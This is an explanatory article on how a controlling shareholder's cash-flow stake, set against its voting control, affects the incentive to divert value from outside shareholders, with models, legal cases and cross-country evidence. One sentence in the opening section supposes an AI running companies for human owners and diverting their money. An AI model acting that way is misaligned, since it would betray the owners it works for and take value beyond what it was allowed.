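# The Controller's Cash-Flow Stake as an Incentive Not to Expropriate

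## Votes, profits and the ways a controller can take value

Many companies have one shareholder, whether a person, a family or an organization, who can decide what the company does. Corporate finance calls this shareholder the controller and the others the outside shareholders. The controller can move money out of the company and keep it, at the outside shareholders' expense. According to a long-standing argument, the controller's own claim on the profits, known as the controller's stake, discourages this, because part of any diverted money already belonged to the controller and some of it is wasted in the process. The larger the stake, the more of that waste the controller bears, and the less there should be to gain from diverting money. An AI that ran companies for human owners might have no stake in them, which raises the questions of what would deter it from diverting money and whether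 giving it shares would protect the owners.

A share gives its holder a vote at shareholders' meetings, which elect the board, and a claim on part of any profits the company pays out. A controller's *control rights* are the fraction of the votes it commands, directly or through other companies. Its *cash-flow rights*, or stake, usually written α, are the fraction of the distributed profits that belongs to it. If every share has one vote and the controller holds its shares directly, the two are equal, so 30% of the shares carries 30% of the votes and 30% of the dividends. Otherwise they can differ, and the *wedge* is control rights minus cash-flow rights, in percentage points.

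Selling shares reduces a shareholder's dividends in proportion, but it may not reduce their power. Someone who cuts a 40% holding to 20% gives up half of their dividends but can usually still run a company whose other shareholders are many and scattered.

### Who controls large companies

The familiar picture of the big company, with thousands of small shareholders and hired managers who answer to none of them in particular, comes from a 1932 book on American business by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) tested how well it describes companies in other countries. They took the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies in the mid-1990s and traced the shareholdings upward to find any ultimate owner. They called a company widely held if no chain of holdings above 20% of the votes led to an owner.

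With control defined as 20% of the votes, only 36% of the companies were widely held. Families controlled 30%, states controlled 18%, and banks, other companies and miscellaneous groups controlled the rest. Using a 10% threshold reduced the widely held share to 24%. On the 20% test, all 20 British companies fitted Berle and Means's description of widely held firms, as did 18 of the Japanese and 16 of the American ones, but Argentina, Austria and Hong Kong had hardly any such companies. In at least 69% of family-controlled companies, a member of the controlling family was also the chief executive or held a chairman's post, and 71% of family-controlled companies had no second large shareholder in a position to object.

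Twenty companies per country is a small sample, and the largest companies are the most likely to have scattered owners. *Corporate Control Across the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) covers 42,700 listed firms of all sizes in 127 countries between 2007 and 2012. Fewer than 30% of firms had a dominant shareholder in the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan. More than 75% had one in Kenya, Ghana, Russia, Romania and the Czech Republic. The share was 47% in India and 78% in Indonesia. Most firms therefore have a controller in many countries, but not in some large ones. Ownership remains concentrated. According to Londero's *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*, an overview of the OECD's 2025 review of corporate governance rules, the three largest shareholders hold more than half the equity in nearly half of the world's listed companies.

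### How votes and profits come apart

A controller who wants to keep the votes while other people supply the money has three main devices: pyramids, dual-class shares and cross-holdings.

In a pyramid, the controller owns part of a company that owns part of another company. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002), a study of East Asian firms, gives the example of a family that owns 11% of firm A, which owns 21% of firm B. When B pays out $100, A receives $21, and the family's share of that is $2.31. The family's cash-flow rights in B are therefore about 2%, the product of the two holdings. Claessens and colleagues measure control by the weakest link in the chain. A casts 21% of the votes in B, but the family holds only 11% of A, so they count the family as controlling 11% of B. The wedge between the family's control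 and its cash-flow rights is just under 9 percentage points.

That count is one of several conventions. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *One Share, One Vote*, describe another that uses only the last link. The family is then credited with A's full 21% of B, provided that 11% is enough to control A. A 10% cutoff meets that condition and gives a wedge of almost 19 points. With the 20% cutoff used by La Porta and colleagues, B would instead be recorded as controlled by a widely held corporation, with no family behind it. Anyone comparing wedges across studies needs to know which rule the researchers used.

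Extra layers stretch the gap quickly. If the controller holds a fraction s₁ of the top company, which holds s₂ of the next, and so on down to the company that does the actual business, then

α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

A controller who owns 50% at each of three levels of a pyramid keeps formal control of every company in it and owns 12.5% of the profits at the bottom. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) prove in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* that for any stake, however small, some pyramid gives the holder complete control.

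Dual-class shares also separate votes from profits, but within a single company, which issues one kind of share with many votes and another with few or none. The proxy statement from Meta (2026) gives a current example. Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share one. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls nearly all of the 342 million Class B shares and very few of the 2.2 billion Class A shares. He therefore controls 60.8% of the votes but only about 13.5% of all shares. If every share earns the same dividend, the wedge between his votes and his cash-flow stake is about 47 percentage points.

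Controllers can combine the devices. In the mid-1990s Peter Munk, the founder and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, held 79.7% of the votes but only 7.3% of the capital in a listed holding company called Horsham. Horsham owned 16.3% of Barrick, so Munk's share of Barrick's profits was roughly 1.2% (7.3% of 16.3%). La Porta and colleagues, who report the case, had to classify Barrick as widely held under their 20% test, although they had no doubt that Munk ran it.

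Cross-holdings are shares that companies in a group own in one another. The controller, who runs the group, directs the votes on all of them. Take two identical companies. The controller owns a fraction s of each, and each owns a fraction h of the other, so the controller commands s + h of the votes. Dividends on the cross-held shares only travel from one company to the other. In the end all the profits reach either the controller, with s, or the public, with 1 − s − h. The controller's stake is therefore

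α = s / (1 − h).

If s is 10% and h is 45%, the controller has 55% of the votes and about 18% of the profits.

Pyramids were the most common of the three in the data of La Porta and colleagues, who found them in 26% of the large companies that had an ultimate owner. Multiple share classes mattered less, since buying 20% of a company's votes still took 18.6% of its capital on average. Cross-holdings looked rare outside a few countries such as Sweden and Germany, though Adams and Ferreira suspect that researchers miss many of them because loops through several companies are hard to trace. They also report that dual-class shares were becoming less common in Europe in the early 2000s. The law has since become more permissive. By Londero's figures, 60% of the jurisdictions in the OECD review allowed shares with unequal votes in 2024, up from 44% in 2020.

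### Tunneling

*Private benefits of control* are anything of value, monetary or not, that the controller gets and the outside shareholders do not. Examples include the influence that comes with owning a newspaper and a job for a cousin. *Tunneling*, or diversion, means taking such benefits by moving value out of the firm. The word "tunneling" comes from the Czech Republic in the 1990s, where people compared the looting of newly privatized companies to removing their assets through an underground tunnel.

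The family in the pyramid illustrates the temptation to expropriate. If firm B pays a dividend of $100, the family gets $2.31. If B instead overpays by $100 for supplies from a company the family owns outright, the family gets the whole $100, less the cost of the maneuver, and other shareholders bear $97.69 of the overpayment.

Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, and Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2014), in *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling*, catalog the methods. The main ones are:

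- Transfer pricing: the firm sells its output to the controller's private company below the market price, or buys its supplies there above it.
- Cheap loans: the firm lends to the controller's other businesses at a low rate, or guarantees their debts for nothing.
- Asset sales: the firm sells a building to the controller's own company for half its value, or buys one from that company for double.
- Excessive pay: the firm pays the controller, as chief executive, several times what a hired manager would cost.
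- Taken opportunities: the controller privately sets up the profitable new venture that the firm could have started itself.
- Dilution: the firm issues new shares cheaply to the controller alone, which shrinks everyone else's fraction.

Atanasov and colleagues compare a firm to a grove of apple trees. A controller who uses transfer pricing or inflated pay takes some of this year's apples and can take more next year. Underpriced asset sales take trees. Dilution takes part of the title to the grove without removing any apples or trees. The same insiders can do all three. In the paper's account of Gazprom, the Russian gas company, insiders sold gas cheaply to intermediaries they controlled, transferred gas fields and pipelines to related parties at low prices, and arranged to buy Gazprom shares at low prices.

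### Why much of it is legal

Theft and fraud are crimes everywhere, but most of the methods on the list are ordinary transactions at a bad price. Companies have to buy supplies, make loans and pay their chief executives, so a court reviewing any one deal must decide whether the price was a mistake, a fair bargain or a gift.

Johnson and colleagues explain that courts can apply two principles, the duty of care and the duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to act as a reasonable person would in their position. Courts apply it leniently, through what American lawyers call the business judgment rule. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest, they get the benefit of the doubt, and a shareholder who sues has to show negligence or willful harm. The stricter duty of loyalty forbids insiders to profit at the shareholders' expense and allows a judge to ask whether a deal with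 the controller was fair. The outcome of a case therefore depends heavily on which duty the court applies. Courts in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States tend to apply the duty of loyalty to a controller's dealings with the firm. Courts in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, which put more weight on written rules and predictability, have often accepted any deal with a plausible business purpose.

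In a French case, the Peronnet family controlled a company that needed a warehouse. The family set up a second company, which it owned alone. That company bought land, borrowed to build the warehouse, leased it to the first company and repaid the loan out of the rent. An outside shareholder sued, arguing that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to the first company. Without examining whether the rent was fair, the court ruled for the family because sales had grown and the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose.

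Volkswagen held 75% of Audi when it bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share, using a valuation that Volkswagen had supplied. Two weeks later, it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14% block. The German Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, reasoning that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty.

American law also has gaps. The business judgment rule protects both executive pay that disinterested shareholders have approved and empire building, in which the controller benefits from the firm's size.

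These cases date from before 2000, and many countries have tightened their rules since. Londero reports that between 2014 and 2024, the share of jurisdictions requiring the board to approve significant deals between a company and its insiders rose from 54% to 87%, and the share barring the interested party from voting on them rose from 30% to 83%. The bar on voting is probably more useful, because a controller with most of the votes can usually choose the board.

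### Tobin's q

Controllers seldom disclose what they take, and outsiders often cannot tell a private benefit from a business expense. Meta, for example, reported $25.1 million of compensation for Zuckerberg in 2025, most of it for personal security and private aircraft. The company says the security spending serves its business because the threats arise from his role. Because diversion is hard to observe directly, researchers mostly infer it from the price that investors will pay for the shares.

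The usual measure is *Tobin's q*, a firm's market value divided by the value of its assets. Suppose a company has no debt and owns assets worth $100 million. If investors trusted the controller not to divert any profits, they would pay $130 million for all the shares, and q would be 1.3. If they expected the controller to divert a tenth of the profits every year, they would pay only $117 million, and q would be 1.17. Tobin's q reflects diversion that investors fear as well as diversion that has already begun.

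A firm's q also reflects much besides expropriation. A firm with good growth prospects has a high q whoever controls it. Past looting can have little effect on q, because a firm that loses half its assets has a smaller numerator and a smaller denominator. Claessens and colleagues point out that accounting rules also distort q. A parent company's q will be too low if its books include all the assets of a partly owned subsidiary while its share price reflects only the part it owns. This is a problem for research on controllers, because pyramids consist of partly owned subsidiaries.

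## Why a larger stake should mean less diversion

Investors who buy shares in a controlled company have to guess how much the controller will divert. Economists have modeled how that amount depends on the controller's stake. The oldest model starts with a founder who owns a whole company and sells part of it.

### The founder who sells shares

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, considered a manager who owns all of a firm and spends some of its money on things that are pleasant but not profitable, such as thick carpets, an oversized computer, gifts to charity and supplies bought from friends. A sole owner pays for all of this, and stops when another dollar of luxury gives less satisfaction than a dollar of cash. An owner who has sold 5% of the shares pays 95 cents of each dollar, and keeps spending until another dollar of luxury is worth less than 95 cents to them. In general,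 a manager with a stake of α pays α dollars of each dollar the firm spends on luxuries.

Suppose a grander office would cost the firm $100,000, add nothing to its profits, and be worth $70,000 to the founder. A founder who owned the whole firm would turn it down. A founder with 60% of the shares would bear only $60,000 of the cost, and so would gain $10,000 by buying it. The purchase would still be wasteful, because the firm would spend $100,000 on something worth $70,000.

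Jensen and Meckling show that the founder bears the loss if the buyers of the shares anticipate the spending. Say the firm is worth $1 million without the office. Buyers who expected the founder to keep acting like a sole owner would pay $400,000 for 40% of it. Buyers who expect the founder to buy the office will pay $360,000. The founder then has $360,000 in cash, shares worth $540,000, and an office they value at $70,000, for a total of $970,000. That is $30,000 less than they would have if they could make a binding promise not to buy the office. Founders therefore have a reason to accept auditors and restrictions on their own spending, and to sell shares only if they have a good enough use for the cash.

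This protects only investors who buy at a price that accounts for diversion. If the controller's stake later falls unexpectedly, existing shareholders bear their part of the resulting loss.

Jensen and Meckling thought it likely that the most important conflict was over effort, rather than perks such as carpets, because a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to search for new ventures or learn about new technologies. So if firms whose controllers own more have a higher Tobin's q, either harder work or less diversion could explain it.

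### How much a controller diverts

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, applied the same reasoning to a controller who diverts profits. In their model, the controller takes a fraction s of the firm's profits and pays out the rest as dividends. (Here s no longer stands for a shareholding, as it did for pyramids and cross-holdings.) Diversion uses up some of the money because the controller has to set up intermediary companies and run legal risks. The controller alone pays this cost, which is c(k, s) as a fraction of profits, where k is the strength of shareholder protection.

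The model needs four assumptions about the cost:

- It is higher where shareholders have better protection.
- It rises with the amount diverted.
- Each further dollar costs more to divert than the one before.
- Better protection also raises the cost of that further dollar. La Porta and colleagues call this the crucial assumption.

For each dollar of profit, the controller ends up with

α(1 − s) + s − c(k, s).

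The first term is the controller's share of the dividends, the second is the diverted money and the third is the cost of diverting it. Now let the controller consider diverting a little more. Each extra dollar brings in a dollar, loses α dollars of dividends and adds the marginal cost of diversion, meaning the cost of that extra dollar alone. It is worth taking as long as the marginal cost is below 1 − α. The controller therefore stops where

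marginal cost of diversion = 1 − α.

Setting the derivative of the controller's payoff with respect to s to zero gives the same condition. A larger stake makes the right-hand side smaller. Since the marginal cost rises with the amount diverted, the controller diverts less.

To get numbers out of the model, one has to choose a cost function. La Porta and colleagues use c = ks²/2 for one of their results. The marginal cost is then ks, and the fraction diverted is

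s* = (1 − α)/k.

The parameter k has no natural unit. In the table, k = 2 represents weak protection and k = 10 represents strong protection.

| Controller's stake (α) | Profits diverted, weak protection (k = 2) | Profits diverted, strong protection (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 0% | 50% | 10% |

Outside shareholders pay for the profit they expect to be left after diversion. In the model, they value each dollar of the firm's assets at q = (1 − s*)R, where s* is the share of profit the controller diverts and R is profit per dollar of assets before diversion. If R is 1.3, q under weak protection is 1.04 when the controller has a 60% stake and 0.65 when the controller has none. Under strong protection, q is 1.25 with the 60% stake and 1.17 without it. La Porta and colleagues then tested these predictions on large firms in 27 rich countries.

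In the formula, a larger stake can substitute for stronger legal protection. A controller with no stake diverts 10% of profits under strong protection (k = 10). Under weak protection (k = 2), diversion falls to that level only when the stake reaches 80%. The stake also makes more difference where the law is weak. Ten more percentage points of ownership reduce diversion by five points of profits when k is 2, but by only one point when k is 10. This difference depends on the quadratic cost function, and La Porta and colleagues could not establish it for cost functions in general.

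In the model, the firm's history fixes the controller's stake, but founders partly choose how much to sell. La Porta and colleagues mention a more general model, by Shleifer and Wolfenzon, in which founders end up with smaller stakes in countries that protect shareholders better. Countries where controllers hold smaller stakes could therefore have less diversion, even though a larger stake would have reduced diversion in each firm.

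Diversion rises at a steady rate as the controller's stake falls, with no jump at zero. Under weak protection, reducing the stake from 60% to 10% raises diversion by 25 percentage points, and reducing it from 10% to zero adds another five. A controller with no stake still leaves half of the profits in the firm under weak protection, and nine-tenths under strong protection, because taking more would cost more than it brought in.

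### Why diversion has to be wasteful

If diverting money cost nothing, a cash-flow stake alone would not deter it, because diversion would be profitable for anyone who owned less than the whole firm. A controller with a 60% stake who moved a dollar from the firm to a private account would give up 60 cents of dividends and come out 40 cents ahead. A controller with a 99% stake would still come out one cent ahead.

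The controller's stake and the waste from diversion together deter diversion. If diverting a dollar wastes w dollars, the controller gains 1 − w and gives up α, the controller's share of that dollar. Leaving the dollar in the firm is better for the controller only if α + w is greater than 1. A controller with a 60% stake will leave it there if diversion would waste more than 40 cents, but one with a 10% stake will do so only if it would waste more than 90 cents.

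Jensen and Meckling had set this problem aside in a footnote, which excludes the manager who can steal cash at a constant rate of loss. They compare that loss to a fence's commission. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1998), in *Why Higher Takeover Premia Protect Minority Shareholders*, modeled the waste explicitly. In their model, an acquirer who has just won control of a company decides how much of its value to divert. Diverting the first dollar wastes almost nothing, but each further dollar yields less than the one before, and the last yields nothing. An acquirer who holds more shares bears more of this waste and so diverts less, and one who holds all the shares diverts nothing.

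In this model, the acquirer does not want to hold many shares. Each small shareholder does better to keep its shares unless the bid matches what they will be worth after the takeover, so the acquirer makes no profit on the shares it buys. Its profit comes only from private benefits and any shares it already had, and a larger holding would make the private benefits less worth taking. It therefore bids low and stops at the 50% it needs for control. This suggests that a controller who can choose the size of its stake may well avoid one large enough to discourage diversion.

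In *One Share – One Vote*, a survey of the theory, Burkart and Lee (2008) point out that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that each additional dollar diverted wastes more than the last. If every diverted dollar wasted the same amount, the controller would take either nothing or as much as the law let them get away with. For example, if the waste was always 30 cents per dollar, controllers with more than 70% of the profits would divert nothing and all the others would divert as much as they could, so raising a stake from 10% to 60% would change nothing.

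Whether waste really rises probably depends on how the controller diverts money. A controller can usually get away with a little overpay, while taking an enormous salary risks a lawsuit. But someone who has already set up a private trading company, as Gazprom's insiders did, can probably sell a second year's output through it with less waste than the first. The smooth decline in the table comes from the cost function, and only evidence can show whether real controllers respond to their stakes in that way.

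### Choosing a worse project

A controller can also harm outside shareholders without moving any money out of the firm. Bebchuk and colleagues model a controller choosing between two investment projects. Project Y is worth more in total, but Project X brings the controller larger private benefits, perhaps because it gives business to a company the controller owns outright.

Let V be a project's total value, including the private benefits B. All the shareholders divide V − B between them, and the controller alone gets B. The controller's payoff from a project is therefore α(V − B) + B. Write ΔV for the amount by which Y is worth more than X in total, and ΔB for the extra private benefit from X. Comparing the two payoffs shows that the controller picks the worse project whenever

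ΔV < ((1 − α)/α) × ΔB.

Suppose the extra private benefit is $5 million. A controller with half the profits will accept a loss of total value of up to $5 million to get it. The limit rises to $45 million with a 10% stake and $495 million with a 1% stake, and with no stake there is no limit. In the 10% case, if total value falls by $45 million while the controller gains $5 million, the shareholders as a group must have lost $50 million. The controller's tenth of that loss is $5 million, which cancels the gain.

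The limit rises faster and faster as the stake shrinks. Cutting the stake from 50% to 40% raises the limit by $2.5 million, while cutting it from 10% to 5% raises the limit by $50 million. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that agency costs (the losses that arise when a decision-maker's interests differ from the owners') could be ten or more times as large in firms whose controllers own a small share of the profits as in firms with majority owners.

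The same inequality applies to the size of the firm. If an asset gives the controller private benefits equal to 5% of its value, a controller with a 50% stake will let the firm sell it only for at least 5% more than it is worth. A controller with a 10% stake will hold out for at least 45% more. Firms whose controllers hold small stakes should therefore tend to hoard cash and grow into conglomerates.

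*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) states the condition more simply. A controller gains from a harmful decision if α times the company's loss is less than the private benefit. For a benefit of $100 million, a controller with a 25% stake will accept a company loss of up to $400 million, and one with 5% will accept up to $2 billion. (These figures are the total loss to shareholders, before subtracting the controller's private benefit.) One of the paper's examples is a founder who stays on as chief executive after ceasing to be the best person for the job. Courts would rarely interfere, because the business judgment rule generally covers such decisions.

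All these figures are upper limits. A controller with a 1% stake would accept a $495 million loss for a $5 million benefit, but may never find a project with such terms. Shareholders' actual losses depend on which opportunities arise, and the models do not show which ones will.

### Where the two models disagree

In the model of La Porta and colleagues, a controller with no stake diverts half or a tenth of the profits, depending on the law, which is only slightly more than a controller with a 10% stake would divert. By contrast, in the model of Bebchuk and colleagues, a controller with no stake would accept any loss to the firm.

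The two models differ in who bears the waste. La Porta and colleagues assume that the controller bears all of it, whatever the size of the controller's stake. In the project model, the waste is the lower value of the chosen project, which shareholders bear in proportion to their holdings, so a controller with no stake bears none of it.

A small change to the first model shows how much this matters. Let the firm pay the cost of diversion instead of the controller. The controller then receives α(1 − s − c) + s, and stops where

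marginal cost of diversion = (1 − α)/α.

This is the same ratio as in the project model, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. Under strong protection, a controller with a 60% stake now diverts about 7% of profits, up from 4%. A controller with a 10% stake, who previously diverted 9%, now takes 36% of profits and wastes the other 64%, leaving no dividends. La Porta and colleagues remark that their main results do not depend on who pays. That is right about the direction of the effect, since a larger stake still means less diversion, but the amounts diverted at small stakes are much larger.

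In practice, diversion exposes the controller to prosecution and damage to their reputation, and the firm also loses money, for example on an unnecessary factory. A controller who owns little or none of the firm is deterred only by the personal consequences, so which model is more accurate depends on how strong those consequences are.

Bebchuk and colleagues discuss two such restraints, law and reputation. Controllers who want to sell more shares in the future will get a poor price if investors expect diversion, so reputation does less to restrain a controller who has no plans to raise money again. After the Russian firm Menatep faced accusations of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of Yukos, an oil company it controlled, it bought another oil company, Eastern Oil. The share price of Eastern's subsidiary Tomskneft fell sharply. Bebchuk and colleagues also cite a study of South Africa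 by Barr, Gerson and Kantor, who found that controlling shareholders with better reputations tended to hold smaller stakes. Investors there may have accepted a good reputation in place of a large stake.

The threat of dismissal is another deterrent. Hired managers of widely held companies own very little stock, but shareholders can vote them out and a hostile bidder can replace them. Majority owners cannot be removed this way, but they bear most of any loss they cause. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about controllers who have a small stake but enough votes to be safe from removal, because neither restraint applies to them.

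### What the argument assumes

Every version of the argument depends on the controller valuing dividends, and whether they do depends on who makes the decisions. If a state owns 60% of a company, the state's dividends go to the treasury, and the official who runs the company for the state may receive none of them. Because the official has no stake of their own, the state's 60% does little to deter them from giving the company's contracts to a friend.

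A controller who does not care about money fits less easily into these models. The prospect of dividends would not deter them from diverting cash, but they would have no reason to divert it unless they needed it for some other purpose. They might still want to use the company itself for ends that its other shareholders do not share.

A stake also deters diversion only if the controller expects to still hold it when dividends arrive, and if the firm will have profits to pay them from. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunneling*, built a model in which any money the controller does not steal stays invested in the firm and earns a gross return R. A dollar left in the firm is then worth αR to a controller with stake α, and the amount stolen is proportional to 1 − αR. When R is 1.2, a controller with a 50% stake steals 40% of what they would steal with no stake. When R is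 0.8, they steal 60%. If the firm's investments will return nothing, they steal as much as they would with no stake.

Debt complicates this pattern, because a firm that cannot pay its debts closes and the controller loses everything it might have yielded later. In a moderately bad year, the controller in the model steals less than usual to keep the firm alive, and may even put private money into it, which Friedman and colleagues call propping. In 1999, for example, Lee Kun Hee, the head of the family that controls Samsung, used some of his own wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was close to bankruptcy. In a very bad year, the controller gives the firm up and takes as much as possible. Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999), in *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis*, found that weak protection of minority shareholders explained the falls in currencies and share prices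 in 1997 and 1998 better than the usual economic measures did, perhaps because managers took more as prospects got worse.

In that model, a controller may save a firm partly to be able to steal from it again. Even a controller with no stake could therefore find it worthwhile to take less this year to keep the firm alive. The outside shareholders would still have a firm, but the controller would continue to divert money from it.

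Finally, the controller must not value any other goal more than their shares. In the project model, B is a sum of money, but it can stand for anything the controller would put a price on. Bebchuk and Kastiel include a founder's legacy and the chance to move the world in a direction the controller favors. Controllers can lose no more on their shares than the shares are worth, which is $1 billion for a 10% stake in a $10 billion company. A controller with that stake who would give up more than $1 billion for a cause would be willing to sacrifice the whole company to it. With a 60% stake, the cause would have to be worth more than $6 billion to them.

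Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that entrepreneurs want to keep control to pursue a vision that investors may not share or be able to judge, not to take private benefits. In their view, everyone gains when the vision succeeds. If so, the project a founder prefers will often also be the more valuable one, and the small stake does no harm. The inequality still matters when the founder is wrong, or is too attached to the vision to drop it when it fails, because a founder with 5% of the shares bears only 5% of the resulting losses.

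## Large firms in 27 rich countries

If a controller's stake discourages diversion, outside investors should pay more for shares in firms whose controllers have larger stakes. La Porta and colleagues tested this on 539 large firms in 27 rich countries, using data mostly from 1995 and 1996. Firms whose controllers had larger stakes did have a higher Tobin's q, but the difference was small and the statistical evidence for it was modest.

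### Measuring stakes and values

For each country, the sample contains the 20 largest non-financial firms with a shareholder holding more than 10% of the votes (19 firms in Israel). La Porta and colleagues left out widely held firms so that every firm would have someone with the power to divert money. They hoped that differences in the controller's cash-flow stake would then capture differences in the incentive to do so.

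Each controller's stake was calculated by tracing shareholdings up to the ultimate owners and multiplying the holdings along each chain, as for a pyramid. If several chains led from the controller to the firm, the results were added. For example, a family that owns 50% of a holding company that owns 40% of a firm, and also owns 5% of the firm directly, has a stake of 25%. The average controller in the sample had 29% of the profits and 39% of the votes. The average stake ranged by country from 12% in Sweden to 48% in Greece.

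For firms with more than one class of shares, the q figures generally use the price of the most widely traded class, which usually has fewer votes. This suits the test because outside shareholders pay that price. La Porta and colleagues also corrected q for the accounting distortion that partly owned subsidiaries cause. They found a correlation of 0.83 between the corrected and uncorrected figures, and report results only for the uncorrected ones.

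The study measured legal protection in two ways, by whether a country's company law came from the English common-law tradition or from civil law, and by an index of shareholder rights. The index gives one point for each of six rules, such as letting shareholders vote by mail. The median score was 2 in civil-law countries and 4 in common-law countries. The regressions also adjust for each firm's recent sales growth, a rough measure of its growth prospects.

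A stock-market boom in Sweden raises the q of all 20 Swedish firms, so they are not 20 independent observations. La Porta and colleagues therefore used country random effects, which allow for a component that all firms in a country share. The usual alternative, fixed effects, gives each country its own baseline and compares firms only with others in the same country. It could not have measured the effect of the law, because the law is the same for every firm in a country.

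### The size of the effect

The table shows how much higher q is when the controller's stake is ten percentage points larger, for example 30% instead of 20%. The figures follow from the coefficients that La Porta and colleagues published. The industry-adjusted rows use a firm's q minus the world median for its industry.

| Measure of legal protection | Weaker protection (civil law, or index score of 2) | Stronger protection (common law, or index score of 4) |
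|---|---|---|
| Legal origin | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Legal origin, industry-adjusted | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Shareholder-rights index | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Shareholder-rights index, industry-adjusted | 0.025 | 0.010 |

For the unadjusted index, La Porta and colleagues give larger figures in their text, about 0.05 and 0.03. These appear to be an error, because their coefficients give 0.05 for a country with a score of 0 and 0.03 for one with a score of 2.

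They call the incentive effect small even in civil-law countries. For a firm with no debt and $100 million of assets, ten more percentage points of ownership by the controller are associated with an extra $2.6 million of market value in a civil-law country and $1.6 million in a common-law country. Being in a common-law country rather than a civil-law one is associated with an extra $28 million, or a q higher by 0.28. That is more than the gain associated with raising the controller's stake in a civil-law firm from zero to 100%.

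The estimate for the law is itself uncertain. It loses statistical significance when the regression adjusts for firm size. The common-law group also includes both the United States, where the median q was 3.08, far higher than in any other country, and Hong Kong, where it was 1.16, lower than in the typical civil-law country.

A small effect on q could still mean a fair amount of diversion. In the quadratic version of the model, q rises with the stake at a rate of R/k. If R is 1.3, the civil-law estimate implies a k of about 5, and a controller with no stake would divert about a fifth of profits. This calculation assumes that a larger stake raises q only by reducing diversion, not by making the controller work harder.

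The regressions also fit a straight line to the data, so they cannot show whether the harm grows faster as the stake approaches zero, as it does in the model of a controller choosing between projects.

### How strong the evidence is

The civil-law estimate of 0.026 has a standard error of 0.013, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.05. It is significant at the 10% level, which means that if the stake had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero less than one time in ten. With the shareholder-rights index, the estimate for the stake is significant at the 5% level. Sales growth and legal origin explain 7.4% of the variation in q between firms, and adding the stake raises this only to 7.7%.

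In every row of the table, the stake matters less where protection is stronger, as the quadratic model predicts. But none of these differences is statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

The result could also reflect differences between countries, if firms are worth more for unrelated reasons in countries where controllers have larger stakes. La Porta and colleagues checked this by measuring each controller's stake relative to the national average. The estimated effect in civil-law countries stayed at 0.026 and was still significant only at about the 10% level. Differences between countries are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check does not address why controllers of more valuable firms in the same country might have chosen to keep more shares.

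An earlier version of the study, with 371 firms and a 20% threshold for control, gave similar but statistically weaker results. In a 2001 draft, La Porta and colleagues report that the 20% threshold also gave similar results in the larger sample. They attribute the stronger statistical results mainly to the extra firms. The effect was larger among the 422 firms with only one shareholder above 10%, which fits a model with a single controller.

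The most serious difficulty is that controllers with larger stakes usually had more votes too, which may have made it easier for them to divert money. La Porta and colleagues suggest that this extra power could have hidden part of the benefit of the stake. The wedge between votes and stakes averaged only 10 percentage points, and in Japan and the United States it was 1 point or less. Adding the wedge to the regression showed no significant effect, but an effect is hard to detect when wedges are so narrow. Claessens and colleagues were better able to separate the stake from control in East Asia. Narrow wedges may be less typical now. According to the OECD, a growing number of newly listed companies have adopted unequal voting rights since the early 2000s, particularly in innovative industries.

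### Wedges in Western Europe

Bennedsen and Nielsen (2006), in *The Principle of Proportional Ownership, Investor Protection and Firm Value*, studied more than 4,000 listed firms in 14 West European countries. They looked mainly at the wedge, and found that investors paid less for firms whose controllers had more votes than cash-flow rights. The discount was larger in firms whose main owners had small stakes, in family firms, and in industries that offer more private benefits.

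In their model, both a hired manager and a controlling owner can divert money. An owner with few votes has to win over other shareholders before acting against the manager, and has to share any diverted money with them. More votes therefore help the owner both to police the manager and to take money. Under fairly general conditions, the second effect is stronger, so outside shareholders lose when the owner has more votes. Once the owner has enough votes for full control, further votes change nothing. The owner's cash-flow stake also affects policing. An owner with no stake does not monitor at all in the model, because such an owner gains nothing by stopping a manager from stealing.

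Firms with wide wedges could be worth less for other reasons, such as their shares being harder to sell. Bennedsen and Nielsen used differences between countries to argue against several such explanations. One is that share prices leave out the premium buyers pay for a controlling block, which could make these firms look less valuable than they are. Block premiums are higher where shareholders have weak protection, so this error should produce a larger discount there, but they found a larger discount where protection was strong.

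Bennedsen and Nielsen found no effect on operating performance. This makes it harder to attribute the discount to diversion, because a controller who overpays for supplies or draws an inflated salary reduces the firm's operating profits. But issuing cheap shares to the controller need not reduce operating profits, and neither does diversion that investors expect but that hasn't happened yet. The discount could reflect either of these, or it could have little to do with diversion. Bennedsen and Nielsen also cite a study of 309 Swedish firms by Cronqvist and Nilsson, who found both lower value and worse performance in firms whose controllers owned only a minority of the shares.

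### Whether strong law can replace a stake

In the quadratic model, strong protection helps most where the controller has a small stake. Bennedsen and Nielsen's results suggest the opposite, since the discount for a wide wedge was larger in countries with strong protection. *Self-dealing Regulations, Ownership Wedge, and Corporate Valuation*, which covers 4,634 firms in 22 countries, reports a similar pattern. Rules that rely on disclosure and shareholder approval of insiders' deals were associated with higher firm value, but the association was weaker when the wedge was wide, possibly because a shareholder vote offers little protection against someone who controls most of the votes.

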